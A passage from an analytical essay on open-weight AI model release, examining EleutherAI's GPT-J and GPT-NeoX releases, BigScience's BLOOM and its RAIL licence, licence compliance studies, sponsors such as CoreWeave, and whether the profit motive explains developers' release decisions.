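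The formula also assumes that release is harmful, which EleutherAI denied. If release is good, having more decision-makers helps, because even if ten groups each had only an even chance of recognising the benefit, at least one would almost certainly go ahead. The curse gives a group reason to distrust its own optimism, but it cannot show whether publishing GPT-J-6B was a mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not favour their advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with the same access presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that people remember such mavericks' successes better than their failures. They add that scholars in past centuries may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good.

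*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes that admission much further and argues that acting without society's consent has usually been beneficial. The discussion of the post cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided on his own that a warning of American missiles was false. But Petrov's decision helped prevent something irreversible, whereas publishing a model's weights is itself irreversible. One reply to the post argues that people should guard against the curse more strongly as more of technology's effects become global and permanent.

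Companies face the same problem. Any company that can train a dangerous model counts as another group in the formula, and companies, many of them Chinese, now publish the strongest open-weight models. Researchers inside a company may also want to publish for reasons unrelated to its profits. Leahy has said he heard that safety staff at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wanted to withhold its influential Chinchilla paper on efficient training, but that colleagues working on capabilities insisted on publishing it. This is hearsay, but it fits the model, in which the most confident people prevail. The curse therefore gives no reason to expect volunteers to do better or worse than companies.

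### Objections to EleutherAI at the time

EleutherAI acknowledged in 2021 that people had repeatedly raised reasonable safety concerns about its project. According to Leahy, some alignment researchers asked why he could not just study GPT-2, the smaller model that OpenAI had already released, and challenged him to name three experiments that needed a larger one. He said he could have named three but thought the question missed the point, because he had learned most from building large models and watching them closely.

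Other critics said that EleutherAI had sped up the field by drawing attention to large models. Leahy replied that researchers at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind had already understood the importance of GPT-3, and that only the alignment community had been slow to notice. Ben Cottier later studied how such models spread.

The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on catastrophic risks, turned down Leahy's application for a grant to EleutherAI. One of the fund's managers later recalled telling him that the project seemed to be mostly capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI more powerful rather than safer. The manager also recalled that the fund was interested in paying some of the same people to do alignment research. This one person's recollection suggests that the fund trusted the members' intentions and abilities but objected to what they were building.

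Another funder also saw a difference between the people and the project. EleutherAI's leadership later reported that Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, had recommended $2.6 million over three years for the group's interpretability research. By then EleutherAI was no longer trying to train the largest open model, so the grant does not show that funders had come to approve of the earlier releases.

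Hobbhahn and Räuker's rough count of papers published in 2021 helps explain the objection. They found 533 that matched keywords for AI safety, against 35,000 to 47,000 on machine learning and AI in general. A model that anyone can download therefore becomes available to a field in which only about one paper in a hundred is about safety. The count doesn't measure how much each paper matters, and most researchers outside safety already had some model to work with.

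### Leahy after EleutherAI

Leahy has moved closer to the critics, although he disputes how much his beliefs have changed. In an interview after he founded Conjecture, he said that releasing GPT-J-6B might have been a mistake, but that he did not think so on the evidence he had seen. He strongly disagreed with newer groups, some of them offshoots of EleutherAI, that favoured releasing everything by default. Conjecture's staff keep even research results inside the company until they have considered whether sharing them is safe.

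He thought this necessary even for safety research, because making a model do what people want often makes it more useful and therefore more powerful. Someone trying to understand a model might stumble on a simple change that made it five times more efficient. He says the discoveries EleutherAI withheld included chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. By his account, the group found it before anyone else and published it later.

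Leahy may also have come to think that published weights speed up AI more than he once believed. A contributor to *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad* describes the view that general human-level AI is already close and mostly requires building the right software around existing models, which open weights would let far more people try. The contributor says Leahy seems to hold this view, but the attribution is tentative and second-hand.

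Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the best-known volunteer project, said he made Conjecture a for-profit company because this would help with hiring and make the work easier to sustain. He also said that its security would not be possible in an open community run by volunteers. He thus found it easier to keep secrets in a business, which is the opposite of what someone who blamed the profit motive would predict, though one case proves little.

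### Trazzi's attempt at a score

Michaël Trazzi, who interviewed Leahy, tried to estimate whether EleutherAI had done more good than harm. He listed eight effects and scored each relative to the harm done by publishing the GPT-3 paper, with −1 meaning equal harm and 1 meaning enough good to cancel that harm out. For each effect, he gave a range that he thought had an 80% chance of containing the true score.

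| Effect | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile, which leading laboratories also used | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Making machine-learning researchers keener on large models | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| Models that the group might publish later | −1 | −0.1 |
| Publishing GPT-J-6B | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Making machine-learning researchers keener on alignment | 0.2 | 1 |
| Core members moving into alignment work | 0.25 | 1 |
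| Making alignment researchers keener to work with present methods | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Creating a place where the two kinds of researcher could talk | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Total | −1 | 3.275 |

Trazzi added up the low ends of the ranges for all eight effects, then the high ends. Because most of the resulting range was above zero, he concluded that EleutherAI's effect was plausibly net positive. He admitted that ranges do not combine this way, since all eight effects are unlikely to be at their worst together. If the effects varied independently and each range were symmetrical, the 80% range for the total would be about 0.3 to 2. That result would have strengthened EleutherAI's case, but it would still depend on the same eight guesses.

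Those guesses rested on very little data. Trazzi had talked with Leahy for three hours, and for hours with someone who had worked on GPT-J-6B. Leahy told him several professors had joined the server out of interest in large models and had come to care about alignment. He also said five core members had changed jobs because of EleutherAI, four of them to work on alignment. Nobody had measured how much the Pile sped up other developers or how much harm the GPT-3 paper did, so even the unit was a guess. The effects also overlap, since having a place to talk is presumably one way the group interested people in alignment.

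The table is also less favourable to open release than its total suggests. The scores for the Pile, GPT-J-6B and possible later models add up to between −1.8 and 0, so all the net benefit comes from the people whom EleutherAI brought into alignment research. On Trazzi's figures, a server that attracted the same people without publishing any models would have done better, though EleutherAI's defenders could say that those people came because the group was building models in the open.

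Trazzi also asked what choice the group had once the work was well under way. Its leaders could hardly delete the server, or tell volunteers who had worked for months that the model would stay private. One reader replied that this was a general way people come to create catastrophic risks. A company under pressure to earn back its investment is in a similar position, but here the volunteers' time alone made stopping difficult.

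### Structured access

Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) proposes that, instead of publishing a model's weights, developers keep the model on their own computers and let outsiders use and study it there. The developer must restrict how people can use the system and prevent them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. The main example is GPT-3. Shevlane does not recommend keeping models entirely private, because outsiders need to study a model to learn enough to make it safe.

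Researchers had already learned a good deal about GPT-3 through OpenAI's service by testing how truthful its answers were and looking for biases. OpenAI later let users fine-tune the model on their own data and see its embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent a piece of text. But the service still did not provide the access to the model's internals that EleutherAI wanted for interpretability research.

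Shevlane suggests that researchers could send in code for the developer to run on the model and receive only the results, as some medical researchers do with private health records. Developers could also give approved researchers accounts with deeper access, and let them study copies saved during training, as EleutherAI did with GPT-NeoX-20B. But every additional view of a model's insides might help an attacker steal it, and Shevlane treats how much a developer can safely expose as an open research problem.

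The tools are another obstacle. A commenter on forum user apc's link post of Shevlane's essay points out that good research tools are hard to build, that making them fit for public use takes more work, and that organisations may not want to share them. The commenter notes that nobody could buy a subscription to Anthropic's interpretability tools.

The developer also decides who gets access to the model and what they may do with it, which was Biderman's complaint about companies that suspended researchers' accounts. Shevlane proposes letting a neutral third party decide which uses are permitted, and suggests that governments could require companies to let outsiders study widely used models. Better access would also weaken the case for publishing weights. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that the research benefits of open weights probably outweigh even a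 large number of deaths, but that those benefits would be substantially lower if companies gave safety researchers better access to their models.

A volunteer group would have trouble offering structured access. EleutherAI would have had to keep GPT-J-6B running on its own machines, vet applicants and monitor what they did, using donated computers and members who worked when they chose. Charging users could have covered the cost, but it would have made the group much more like the companies it criticised. EleutherAI could instead have sent the weights only to researchers it trusted, which would have cost almost nothing. Meta tried that with LLaMA in 2023, and copies soon leaked.

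## The argument for release under an ethical charter and a restrictive licence

BigScience let anyone download BLOOM but wanted some control over how people used it, so it attached legal conditions to the weights. It took these conditions partly from an ethical charter its members had written before the model existed. In a statement in the OECD's *BigScience BLOOM Responsible AI License (RAIL) 1.0*, BigScience conceded that openness and responsible use can conflict but argued that they "are not mutually exclusive".

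### The charter

BigScience first gathered its participants' opinions, and specialists in ethics and law then revised the charter. The group aimed for consensus, and any member had the right to object to a value. Because its members came from many countries, it did not expect them all to share one moral outlook. It borrowed the Confucian idea of harmony, in which different parties coexist and the right course depends on the context.

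The charter sets out five values that BigScience considered worth pursuing for their own sake: inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility. Other values are means to these and can change; working in many languages, for example, serves diversity. Openness means letting researchers anywhere take part and releasing the results, "taking into account the risks" of the model. Responsibility covers the model's effects on society and the carbon emissions from its training.

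Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, who took part in BigScience, argue in *Stronger Together* (2023) that writing a charter is useful in itself because colleagues have to discuss and define what they value. They also admit that many AI charters are too vague to guide anyone, and that a charter is hard to enforce on its own. In its own charter, BigScience accepted that it could not predict every use of its work, and referred readers to the licence and the model's documentation.

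As in EleutherAI's discussions, opponents of release had little reason to take part. The charter already committed the project to releasing the model, so members were left to argue about the conditions.

### From the charter to the data and documentation

The charter's clearest effect on the training data was the choice of languages. BigScience planned to start with the 20 most widely spoken languages and add others, possibly hundreds, with the help of native speakers. BLOOM's training text covered 46 languages. The group also planned a legal guide to help language researchers respect copyright and privacy when using other people's text.

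BigScience's documentation informed its licence, as Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022) explain in *Social Context of LLMs*. The team wrote a model card, a public document describing how a model works, what it is for and where it fails. This required listing foreseeable users and misuses, and the licence forbade some of those misuses. Participants also proposed tests for the model and put them into a common format at a hackathon. Earlier research on bias was of limited help because most of it concerned English. The team warned that its own bias tests could reveal a prejudice but not rule one out.

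BigScience (2022) dated the licence 19 May, while BLOOM was still in training. The tests were still in development in late June, so BigScience had set its conditions before it could know everything the finished model would do. The risk was modest with BLOOM because GPT-3 had already been in use for two years, but it would be much larger with a model whose abilities nobody had seen before.

BigScience first considered a licence that banned commercial use. Jernite and colleagues accepted that commercial incentives shape how language models develop, but they found commercial use hard to define and often less relevant to harm than other features of a use. A harassment campaign may earn no money, for example, and a company can sell translations without hurting anybody. BigScience therefore decided to forbid particular harmful uses, whether or not the user made a profit. The decision concerned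 users' motives rather than developers', but it is still a difficulty for the view that profit separates dangerous AI from safe AI.

### What the licence permits and forbids

The full text of the licence appears in AboutCode's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0*, an entry in an online catalogue of licences. The licence gives everyone free, worldwide and permanent permission to copy BLOOM, change it and pass it on, including for business. Users also receive permission under any patents the contributors hold, but lose it if they sue claiming that the model infringes a patent. The contributors accept no liability for damage unless the law requires it.

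In return, users agree to avoid 13 kinds of use. Several are plainly malicious: exploiting or harming children, spreading falsehoods to hurt others, releasing personal information that could harm someone, harassing or defaming people, impersonating them, and manipulating a vulnerable group in a way likely to cause harm. Two more concern discrimination, one on legally protected grounds and the other based on social behaviour or personality.

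The other restrictions apply even to users with good intentions. Nobody may use BLOOM to give medical advice or interpret medical results, to produce information for courts, police, immigration or asylum, or to make fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights or create a binding obligation. Users must disclose that a machine wrote the text and must not break any applicable law. BigScience excluded some of these uses on ethical or legal grounds, and others because it considered the model too unreliable. The list does not mention weapons or hacking, which now dominate the argument about open models, but the rule against breaking the law would cover many such uses.

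The restrictions also apply to derivatives of BLOOM, including fine-tuned copies and new models trained on BLOOM's output to perform similarly. Anyone who distributes a derivative, or offers it as an online service, must include the restrictions as an enforceable term in the contract with their users and tell those users about them. They must also give recipients a copy of the licence, mark any files they changed, and keep the original copyright notices. According to the *BigScience RAIL Guide*, compliance advice from the South Korean phone company SK Telecom, a custom model made from BLOOM must carry the same restrictions or equivalent ones.

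BigScience also reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely and to update the model electronically, but in practice it could do neither to a copy already downloaded. BigCode later released its code-writing model, StarCoder, under a similar licence, and included a question in its FAQ about what remote restriction meant.

### A lender breaks the rules

BLOOM's licence lets a lender download and fine-tune the model, but not use it to approve loans without human involvement, because a loan agreement is a binding obligation. It is less clear whether automatic refusals are forbidden, since an applicant may have no legal right to a loan. SK Telecom treats both as forbidden. The rule would not apply if an employee made the final decision.

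The lender must then include BigScience's restrictions in its contract with the furniture chain. If it does, the chain will have bought a model for deciding loans under a contract that forbids it to decide loans automatically. The lender could sue the chain for using the model as intended, but seems to have little reason to. If the lender leaves the restrictions out, it commits a second breach, and the chain may never learn that they exist.

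BigScience could take action against the lender for either breach. But the licence names the licensor only as "the participants of BigScience", a collaboration that was already winding down when BLOOM came out. Someone would have to show that they owned the rights or acted for whoever did, and then pay for the case.

It is even less certain who could sue the parties in the chain. Mitchell (2023), a lawyer, discusses a similar case in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, under the general version of the licence, which has almost the same terms. In his example, a company improves a BigScience model and a stranger uses the company's version to harass someone. Mitchell could not tell whether the victim or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether BigScience could sue the company for failing to act. The licence requires the company to make the restrictions enforceable, but it does not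 specify who may enforce them or whether anyone must. A refused loan applicant would be in the same position as the harassment victim.

The answer also depends on whether the case rests on contract or copyright. A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, and the chain made no agreement with BigScience. Copyright can be enforced against someone who never signed anything, but it may not protect weights at all. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that copyright requires a human author, which the numbers a computer sets during training may not have, and it finds no settled precedent. American courts are also generally sceptical of contract terms that a website merely links to without clear notice to the user.

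Countries also differ in how their law treats licence breaches. Pistilli and colleagues report that American and German courts have treated breaches of open-source software licences as copyright infringement. In France, a copyright holder must choose between claiming infringement and claiming breach of contract. The court cases concerned software that people had written, so they do not settle whether a court would protect BLOOM's weights.

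Mitchell thought a stronger licence could oblige companies to enforce the restrictions against their own customers, let the original developers step in, require reports of suspected misuse, and give victims a clear right to sue. He suspected that developers who chose the existing version might be more interested in easing their consciences than in pursuing abusers.

### Vague clauses

BigScience invited criticism of the licence's wording in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion that yjernite of BigScience opened on Hugging Face. One researcher objected to the duty to label machine-written text. The researcher works on linguistic steganography, which hides a secret message inside ordinary-looking text so that a censor does not notice it, and a label would defeat that purpose. The researcher feared that wide use of the clause would threaten the whole field,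 including work that might help people get round censorship. BigScience promised to discuss the point with other members.

The rule against breaking the law creates a similar problem. If a government bans secret messages, a dissident who uses BLOOM to write them may breach the licence as well as the law. BigScience presumably meant the clause to stop fraudsters, but it makes no exception for unjust laws.

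The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, which introduces the general version of the licence, says that someone whose use is forbidden but probably harmless can ask the licensor for permission. This might suit a hospital that wants to test BLOOM on medical questions, if BigScience still answers such requests, but it is little help to a dissident who needs to stay hidden.

Other developers changed BigScience's list of restrictions to suit their models. According to the RAIL Initiative, the licence for Stable Diffusion dropped two of them, the duty to disclose machine-made content and the ban on impersonation. Dropping the ban on impersonation was odd, because the model can produce convincing pictures of real people. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, sorted 77 clauses from seven such licences into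 22 types. They argued for standard wording, with room for special cases such as medicine, because people could not easily tell one licence from another. Standard wording would make the restrictions easier to compare, but courts would still have to interpret them.

### Whether BLOOM counts as open

The conditions also put BLOOM outside the definition of open source that most programmers follow. That definition, from the Open Source Initiative, doesn't allow a licence to discriminate against fields of work, and the free-software movement insists on the freedom to run a program for any purpose. A licence that forbids use for medical advice meets neither requirement. *Behavioural use licensing won't fix the negative impacts of AI* (2022) notes that the researchers who proposed such licences had themselves listed this incompatibility as a difficulty.

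BigScience replied that calling a licence open does not make the use of the model responsible. When people kept asking whether BLOOM was open, the RAIL Initiative adopted the name OpenRAIL for licences that allow free use and redistribution but still restrict what users may do. *From RAIL to Open RAIL* added letters to show what the restrictions cover: D for data, A for an application, M for a model and S for source code. The letters made the licences easier to tell apart, but the name gave "open" a meaning that the Open Source Initiative rejects.

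The disagreement has practical consequences. Some open-source licences, such as the GNU General Public License, forbid anyone to add further restrictions, so developers may be unable to combine work under them with a model under RAIL terms. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, first released its training text, Dolma, with limits on use. According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025), it later switched to a licence without them, which allowed it to release its OLMo models under Apache 2.0, an ordinary open-source licence. The institute gave up its restrictions for the sake of openness, although it had no shareholders to satisfy.

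### Finding a breach

Even a clear rule does little if nobody can tell when someone breaks it. A program can search public code for the name of a restricted model, but it can't usually tell how people use the model. Someone who uses BLOOM for fraud at home leaves no public code to search. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues, who favour these licences, described the tools for tracking compliance as "severely lacking". They suggested hidden marks in a model's output, ways to identify a model by its behaviour, and a public place to report abuse. They also expected some developers to try disabling dangerous abilities in the model instead.

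The RAIL Initiative leaves enforcement to each licensor's discretion. It argues that the restrictions deter misuse even when nobody enforces them, because somebody always could, but concedes that this may not be enough. Mitchell also thinks the threat of a lawsuit can work surprisingly well, at least against people who read the terms and whom a court can find and punish. SK Telecom's guide suggests that some companies do read the terms. Deterrence is therefore more plausible for an established firm deciding whether to automate its loans than for the anonymous scammers and weapon-makers whom critics of open release fear most.

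### Adoption and compliance

RAIL licences spread quickly at first. McDuff and colleagues (2024) found that RAIL's share of licensed models on Hugging Face rose from 1% in September 2022 to 10% in January 2023 and 24%, or 41,700 models, in January 2024. Much of the growth came from image generators, after Stable Diffusion adopted a RAIL licence. RAIL licences ranked only fourth by downloads.

The share then fell to 12.1%, according to a 2025 study by McDuff and colleagues that counted every licence that limits behaviour, including Meta's. Adding models under Meta's Llama 2 licence to the January 2024 figure gives about 26%, so the share had more than halved. The number of models under such licences still grew, from about 45,000 to nearly 80,000, but the number under other licences grew faster. Among the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026, Chae and colleagues found that 106, or 21.2%,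 had an acceptable-use policy. More than 60% had permissive licences, which let people use a model for any purpose.

Adoption figures do not show whether anyone obeys the restrictions. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced models into programs on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Only 0.4% of the programs using a model with a machine-learning licence that limits use kept its terms. By the study's rules, 35.5% of all links between models and programs broke the model's licence, and most of these involved a restricted model inside a program with a permissive licence.

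Those figures measure whether programs carry the right licence terms, and they depend heavily on how one reads the licences. Under a European Union rulebook designed for ordinary software, only 3.2% of the same links were violations. The study's own rulebook counts a program as a violation if it drops the model's terms, but the study identified models by name in the code, and a program that only fetches a model from Hugging Face may not be distributing it. The study also did not look for forbidden uses, so it could count a harmless email summariser as a violation and miss a swindler's program that had the right licence.

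Developers neglect much simpler duties too. Permissive licences usually require little more than a copy of the licence and a copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that only 3.2% of the permissively licensed models they checked had both. When a model did have them, 5.75% of the programs that used it preserved its notice. By contrast, 74.2% of the GitHub programs had both documents for their own code. The poor record of restrictive licences may therefore be due less to resistance to the restrictions than to the habits of people who download models. Either way, BigScience's plan depended on each developer passing the terms to the next, and few appear to do so.

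There is little evidence about enforcement. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that courts had not yet tested clauses on responsible use. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, makes a similar point about the custom terms that companies now attach to their models. Until a court rules on one, the legal force of these restrictions is uncertain.

### Company licences in 2026

Lambert, who helped build the OLMo models, compares the terms of current open-weight models in slides for a Harvard lecture. The table compares some of these terms with BLOOM's.

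| Model | Developer | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BigScience | Free for business; 13 forbidden uses |
| Llama 4 | Meta | Acceptable-use policy; products must display "Built with Llama" |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | Acceptable-use policy; separate agreement for services running the model above $20 million in revenue |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | Acceptable-use policy; separate agreement above $20 million a year |
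| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Separate agreement for services running the model above $20 million; large products must display its name |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | Security review for companies with revenue above $10 billion |
| Gemma 4 | Google | Apache 2.0 |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Apache 2.0 |

Several of these conditions protect the developer's business. Moonshot AI, for example, lets small firms use Kimi K3 freely but requires an agreement with any large company that sells access to it. BigScience instead allowed any amount of commercial use but forbade uses it thought harmful. Meta and MiniMax impose both kinds of restriction.

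Google and DeepSeek have moved away from use restrictions. Google's earlier Gemma models came with a list of prohibited uses and a clause letting Google restrict use remotely, but Gemma 4 has neither. DeepSeek limited the use of its V3 model, then released R1 under the permissive MIT licence. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but Chae and colleagues found no reference to it in the models' documentation or licences. Those licences are mostly Apache 2.0, so the policy may have no legal force.

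A developer's motive does not reliably predict the licence terms it chooses. Neither EleutherAI nor BigScience sought profit, but EleutherAI allowed almost any use of its largest model, while BigScience wrote 13 restrictions into its licence. Companies are just as divided. The developers of Stable Diffusion, for example, adopted a restrictive licence, dropped it for an open-source one and later returned to a restrictive one.

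## The argument that these projects do not isolate the profit motive

EleutherAI and BigScience did not seek a profit, but EleutherAI trained its models on computers borrowed from companies. BigScience used a French public supercomputer, and a company, Hugging Face, coordinated the work. This reliance on outside organizations is one reason to doubt that their record can show what profit does to a developer. They also differ from OpenAI, the company people usually compare them with, in what they publish as well as in their aims, which makes the effect of profit hard to isolate.

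### What CoreWeave got for its processors

CoreWeave began as a cryptocurrency miner, then started renting Nvidia graphics processors to companies that wanted to train AI (Fortune, 2025). On 2 January 2021, Biderman announced CoreWeave's deal with EleutherAI on the group's server. CoreWeave would supply enough processors to train a model of GPT-3's size. In return, according to the message, which EleutherAI later reprinted, the group would thank the company "very loudly", publish the weights for anyone to use, and try to distil the model into something easier to run. No money would change hands. Biderman added that the group had already planned to distil and publish the model, and that CoreWeave liked open-source code and wanted to break Microsoft's monopoly.

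These terms suited a company that rents out processors, because a free model that needs powerful hardware gives people a reason to rent that hardware. On 2 February 2022, a week before EleutherAI published the weights of GPT-NeoX-20B, CoreWeave began selling access to the model through GooseAI, a joint venture with Anlatan (CoreWeave, 2022). Anlatan's subscription service, NovelAI, already used GPT-J to help customers write stories. CoreWeave advertised that customers could save more than 70% by switching to GooseAI, which required changing two lines of code.

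CoreWeave also got free help with its equipment. It had built a cluster of processors for the project, and when the first results were disappointing, the volunteers spent two weeks improving the cluster's performance by trial and error. The company was worth about $19.4 billion when its shares began trading in March 2025. Two customers supplied 77% of its revenue, so EleutherAI's model can't have contributed much directly, but the volunteers had helped with an early version of the service that CoreWeave now sells.

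EleutherAI had publicly promised to release the weights on 9 February. In a retrospective, it recalled being "stuck" with that date whether or not it was ready, and said members spent the final week rushing to write and test. The group says it set the deadline to motivate itself, and nothing suggests that CoreWeave imposed it. But anyone who found a serious danger that week would have had to ask the group to break a public promise and the terms of its deal, while its sponsor was already selling the model.

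### Google, Stability AI and the French state

EleutherAI trained its earlier models on chips from Google's TPU Research Cloud. According to Analytics India Magazine, accepted researchers can use clusters of more than 1,000 of these chips for free. To use the chips, the volunteers had to write their first code in TensorFlow, Google's software for building AI, and an even more obscure add-on, and they complained at length about both. Google influenced how they worked, but there is no sign that it had a say in what they released.

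Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, hired most of the EleutherAI members who had experience with image generators, and image research gradually left the group's server. EleutherAI went so quiet in mid-2022 that members wondered whether it was over. Stability AI then gave what the group called "critical support" for its revival.

That revival ended with EleutherAI becoming a non-profit institute. Its announcement said that most contributors could not keep up a forty-hour job and do advanced research on the side, and that donations and grants would now pay more than twenty of them to work full-time. The Decoder listed among the funders Stability AI, Hugging Face, the design company Canva, and CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out processors. EleutherAI's chief engineer, Shivanshu Purohit, told The NonProfit Times that becoming a non-profit had allowed the group to accept money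 from Hugging Face and Stability AI. The change formally committed EleutherAI to a noncommercial purpose, but it also made the group easier for companies to fund.

BigScience, which built BLOOM, depended less on commercial donors. Linåker and colleagues report that the French government subsidised its use of the Jean Zay supercomputer. A state does not need to sell access to a model to justify the expense, so BLOOM is a better example than GPT-NeoX-20B of a large model built without a commercial sponsor's computers. But Hugging Face, which ran the project, makes money from tools for people who use AI models, and each popular model on its site gives more people a reason to visit.

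### Careers and new companies

Members of EleutherAI had career interests even where the group had nothing to sell. Ben Wang, who had helped build GPT-J-6B, and Leo Gao, one of the group's founders, both took jobs at OpenAI. Leahy and Sid Black left to run Conjecture. Another member, Louis Castricato, started CarperAI to make training on human preferences available to every laboratory, academic or commercial, and within about eight months it had 13 full-time staff.

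EleutherAI has been open about the role of pay in these departures. Leahy had found that people won't do boring work without pay. Biderman concluded that it was very hard to keep volunteers while "teaching people skills that pay hundreds of thousands of dollars per year". The institute's staff tripled or quadrupled their pay when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google later hired them, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025).

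A volunteer could gain financially from a release that earned the group nothing, because a well-known public model is good evidence of skill. It is unknown how much this mattered to anyone, and several members have given different reasons for joining, such as boredom during the pandemic. But although the organisation's aim was noncommercial, its members may have had other aims.

### The critique of "open" AI

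In *Open (for Business)*, a 2023 paper on the political economy of AI, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West raise the broader objection that what people call open AI often strengthens the large companies it appears to challenge. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), they write that AI systems, unlike ordinary software, depend on expensive, specialised resources that a few big technology firms now control.

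Anyone with a cheap laptop can run a free word processor, but someone who downloads a large model still has to find processors to run it, and needs many more to train a competitor. If a handful of firms own most of those processors, those firms gain customers from each free model. They can also adopt outsiders' improvements without paying for the work. In an interview on the AI Now Institute's website, West points out that big businesses have long done this with software, and gives the example of IBM's billion-dollar investment in an open-source operating system.

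Companies have described the strategy themselves. Linåker and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that Llama will improve as more people use it. They also cite a leaked Google memo that recommended owning the ecosystem and "letting open source work for us".

Competition authorities have similar worries. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, reports that Britain's regulator counted more than 90 partnerships and investments linking Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The regulator feared that firms controlling what AI developers need might restrict access to protect themselves. The French authority was concerned about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies that specialise in AI, as CoreWeave does.

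Nvidia may soon also own Hugging Face, the site where volunteers publish their models. In September 2026 it agreed to buy the company, which hosts over three million models, for $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that nobody will need Nvidia's processors to use the site, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Sceptics replied that Nvidia could still make models there run fastest on its own hardware. American antitrust officials have asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The companies do not expect to complete the deal before 2027, and it cannot have influenced BLOOM, which came out four years before the agreement.

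Some supporters of open models accept depending on industry. In *Public Intelligence*, a 2026 essay calling for models with public weights, code and training text, the computer scientist Ben Recht says that the computing will require "a massive industrial consortium". He thinks each member would pay very little, and suggests that venture capitalists could fund open models to improve the returns on their other investments.

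Widder, Whittaker and West make a strong case about market power. Their argument is less relevant to safety, since a group can bring customers to a chip company and still test its models thoroughly. It bears on whether profit drives AI risk only if sponsors who want models published also make developers less willing to withhold one.

### Whether the donors decided

The evidence that donors changed EleutherAI's decisions is weak. The group had decided to publish before CoreWeave offered it anything, and the terms Biderman described did not forbid tests or safeguards. Later, with Stability AI and Hugging Face among its funders, it shifted from building ever larger models towards studying how existing models work, which is less obviously useful to a company that wants new ones. It also had funders with other interests, including Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation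 of eBay's founder.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that a prominent venture capitalist offered to raise $100 million for EleutherAI if it gave up its charitable status. Biderman refused, although the sum was more than 30 times EleutherAI's annual budget of under $3 million. Grant-makers still ask her how they can know that she "won't pull an OpenAI". Her refusal kept EleutherAI a charity, but it was not a decision about whether a particular model was safe to publish.

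Donors may have had more influence over which groups existed. CoreWeave wanted published weights and found volunteers who already meant to publish. It would have had much less to gain if the same volunteers had asked for processors to train a model they might keep private. A cautious group could have failed to get processors and left no model to study. If so, the record overstates how keen people without a profit motive generally are to publish, even though no donor ever changed a group's mind.

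### Motive and release

People often test the profit motive by comparing EleutherAI with OpenAI. The difficulty becomes clear when developers are sorted by both motive and release.

| | Publishes the weights | Withholds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Noncommercial** | EleutherAI; BigScience; Allen Institute for AI | OpenAI with the full GPT-2, in February 2019 |
| **Commercial** | Meta with Llama 4; DeepSeek; Moonshot AI | OpenAI with GPT-3; Anthropic with Claude |

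EleutherAI and the OpenAI of GPT-3 sit in opposite corners, so a comparison between them changes the motive and the release together. Suppose someone could score how much care a developer takes, and call the score *C*. The difference between the two corners would then have two parts:

*C*(noncommercial, open) − *C*(commercial, closed) = [*C*(noncommercial, open) − *C*(commercial, open)] + [*C*(commercial, open) − *C*(commercial, closed)]

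Comparing EleutherAI with OpenAI combines the effect of having no profit motive with the effect of publishing the model. Publishing probably lowers a company's score, because a developer that keeps its model can monitor how customers use it and add filters later. If volunteers scored 4, a company that publishes its model scored 3, and a company that does not scored 7, the volunteers would be 3 points behind the closed company, even though having no profit motive raised their score by 1, because publishing lowered it by 4. The comparison between EleutherAI and OpenAI gives only the combined effect, which other pairs of numbers could also produce.

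The top right of the table has only one entry, GPT-2, which was a noncommercial case for just a few weeks. OpenAI was still entirely a non-profit when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and withheld the full model for fear of misuse. It set up its profit-making arm the following month and published the full model that November. OpenAI therefore withheld the model as a non-profit and released it once it could take investors' money, which is the reverse of what the simple theory predicts. But this single case is weak evidence, because OpenAI was presumably planning the new company before February and published the full model after months of watching for misuse.

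OpenAI's longer history does not isolate the profit motive either. It received about $137 million in donations in its first four years. It then began taking investors' money, which Altman said it needed because donations could not pay for the research it planned. The next year it released GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million to train, and withheld the weights. The change of motive may have caused the secrecy, but GPT-3 was also more capable and more expensive than OpenAI's earlier models, and its capability or its cost could also have been a reason to keep the weights private.

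A comparison within one company has the opposite limitation. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models while continuing to withhold those of its leading models. Comparing the two could show how publishing weights changes the care OpenAI takes, but not how the profit motive affects it, because the same company made both decisions.

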